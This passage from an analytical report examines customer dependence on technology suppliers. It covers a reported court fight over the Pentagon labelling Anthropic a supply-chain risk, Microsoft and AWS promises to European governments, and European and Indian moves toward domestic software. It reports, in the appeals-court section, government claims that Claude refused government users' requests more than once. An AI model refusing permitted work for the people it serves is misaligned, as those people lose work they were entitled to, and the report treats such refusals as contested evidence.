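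Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the government, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander planning an operation needs to know beforehand that the software will work, and a dispute over what the contract allows could come at a critical moment. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two bans if officials called it in real time, but this would not have solved that problem.

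The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted much of this reasoning on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the person's motives did not matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it had refused requests from government users more than once.

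The lack of a kill switch did not persuade the majority, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one through training. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

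The evidence about refusals is weaker than it sounds. The incident the government cited most often involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, while the Pentagon used a version made for national security work. Anthropic also worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", which appeared in a list with sabotage, meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that officials disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) said the ruling had left contractors more uncertain. CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, so its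 objection is unsurprising.

The majority's reading fits the words "any person" well, but it has no obvious limit. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and every lab's next version could behave differently. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is reason enough, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI supplier it distrusted.

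The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation remains in force, and the court refused to suspend it in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

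### Was the Pentagon avoiding dependence?

If the Pentagon's stated reasons were sincere, the case supports the argument that a provider's power drives customers away. A very large customer left a supplier that had never cut it off, because it feared what the supplier might do. Anthropic then lost whatever influence its two bans had given it over military AI. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

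Lin's findings suggest a different explanation. If Hegseth mainly wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised him, the case shows a government using its buying power as leverage, and is weak evidence of how customers respond to risk. The Pentagon also wanted a supplier that imposed fewer conditions. If it had wanted independence from suppliers, it would have moved towards models it could retrain itself.

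Both explanations are probably partly true. The worry about relying on a supplier's permission persuaded two appeals judges, but the threats, the public insults and the continuing talks about Mythos are hard to explain as ordinary caution.

The dispute also shows how hard it is for a provider to reassure a customer by giving up control. Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's deployed models, so it couldn't quickly stop their misuse. The Pentagon still regarded Anthropic as a threat because of its influence over future versions. A lab could remove that influence only by handing over a model the customer could train for itself, and the contract would then be the lab's only safeguard.

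Contractors may now leave for reasons unrelated to Claude's reliability. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was seeking a court order when it made that forecast, and the order it won has prevented most of the measures from taking effect.

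### Promises to keep the service running

Microsoft tried to reassure European governments before they had a reason to leave. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. He said Microsoft would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission.

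He also promised that Microsoft would prepare for losing by arranging for European partners to keep services running and storing backup copies of its code in Switzerland for them to use. This second promise may be worth more than the first, because a lawsuit can take months and Microsoft would probably have to obey the order in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

The promises cover only an order to halt operations in Europe, and sanctions on one official are not obviously such an order. They would not have helped Nayara, an Indian company under EU sanctions. Smith also did not promise to keep serving customers Microsoft itself decides to drop.

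In January 2026 AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own staff in the EU, and designed it to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of AWS. That should help in a technical failure or a partial blockade. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court or official could try to exert authority over it through the parent company.

AI labs could make a simpler promise with little loss of safety. A lab could guarantee, say, 60 days' notice of any cut-off for commercial reasons while keeping the right to act at once against misuse. If the notice reduced the loss in the worked example from $20 million to $8 million, the firm would stay until the chance of a cut-off reached 25%, even without a backup. OpenAI's notice to Cursor shows that a lab can do this for a large customer. The promise would not prevent sudden cut-offs ordered by a government.

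### Plans to leave and actual departures

European officials have written their worries about American providers into buying rules. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions over six years. It would score bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law and ability to operate without suppliers outside Europe. France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin the following month. The tender could redirect some spending, but the sum is tiny compared with what Europeans spend on American clouds.

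The best-documented departure is that of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which by October 2025 had moved more than 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs. The disputes over the prosecutor's email and Nayara could not have caused this move, because the state had announced its wider plan in April 2024, before either dispute began. They may have strengthened support for the project. The International Criminal Court later chose open-source software too, but most of Europe's public offices have not made a comparable move.

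India's case also calls for caution about dates. After Microsoft suspended services to Nayara in July 2025, Indian ministers began to promote office software from Zoho, an Indian company. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in September that he was switching to it, and in October the education ministry told its officials to use it. The Hindu reported that month that the email accounts of 1.2 million central government employees had moved to Zoho's platform.

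The move was large, but the accounts came from the government's own email system, not from Microsoft. Zoho had won the contract in 2023. India was also promoting domestic products that autumn because of a trade dispute with the United States, so even the newer announcements may have had little to do with Nayara.

In July 2025, Synergy Research Group estimated that European cloud companies held about 15% of their home market, the same share as in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70%. The estimate came too soon to measure any response to Nayara, but it shows how much business would have to move before Europe stopped depending on American providers.

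The June 2026 order gave governments a stronger reason to act, because it took a leading model away from all their citizens at once. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argued that other countries now had a strong incentive to develop their own models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. They may not act on that incentive, however, and a country that wants its own leading model will need years, a great deal of money and probably American chips.

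Researchers could measure the effect by comparing foreign and American customers before and after June 2026. Both groups lost Fable, but foreigners had more reason to fear another order. If foreigners' use of open-weight or non-American models grew faster than Americans', the order would be a likely cause. The researchers would have to allow for new models and falling prices, which affect some countries more than others. They would also need to ask firms about their backups, because a customer that has prepared to leave but hasn't left looks the same in usage data as one that has done nothing.
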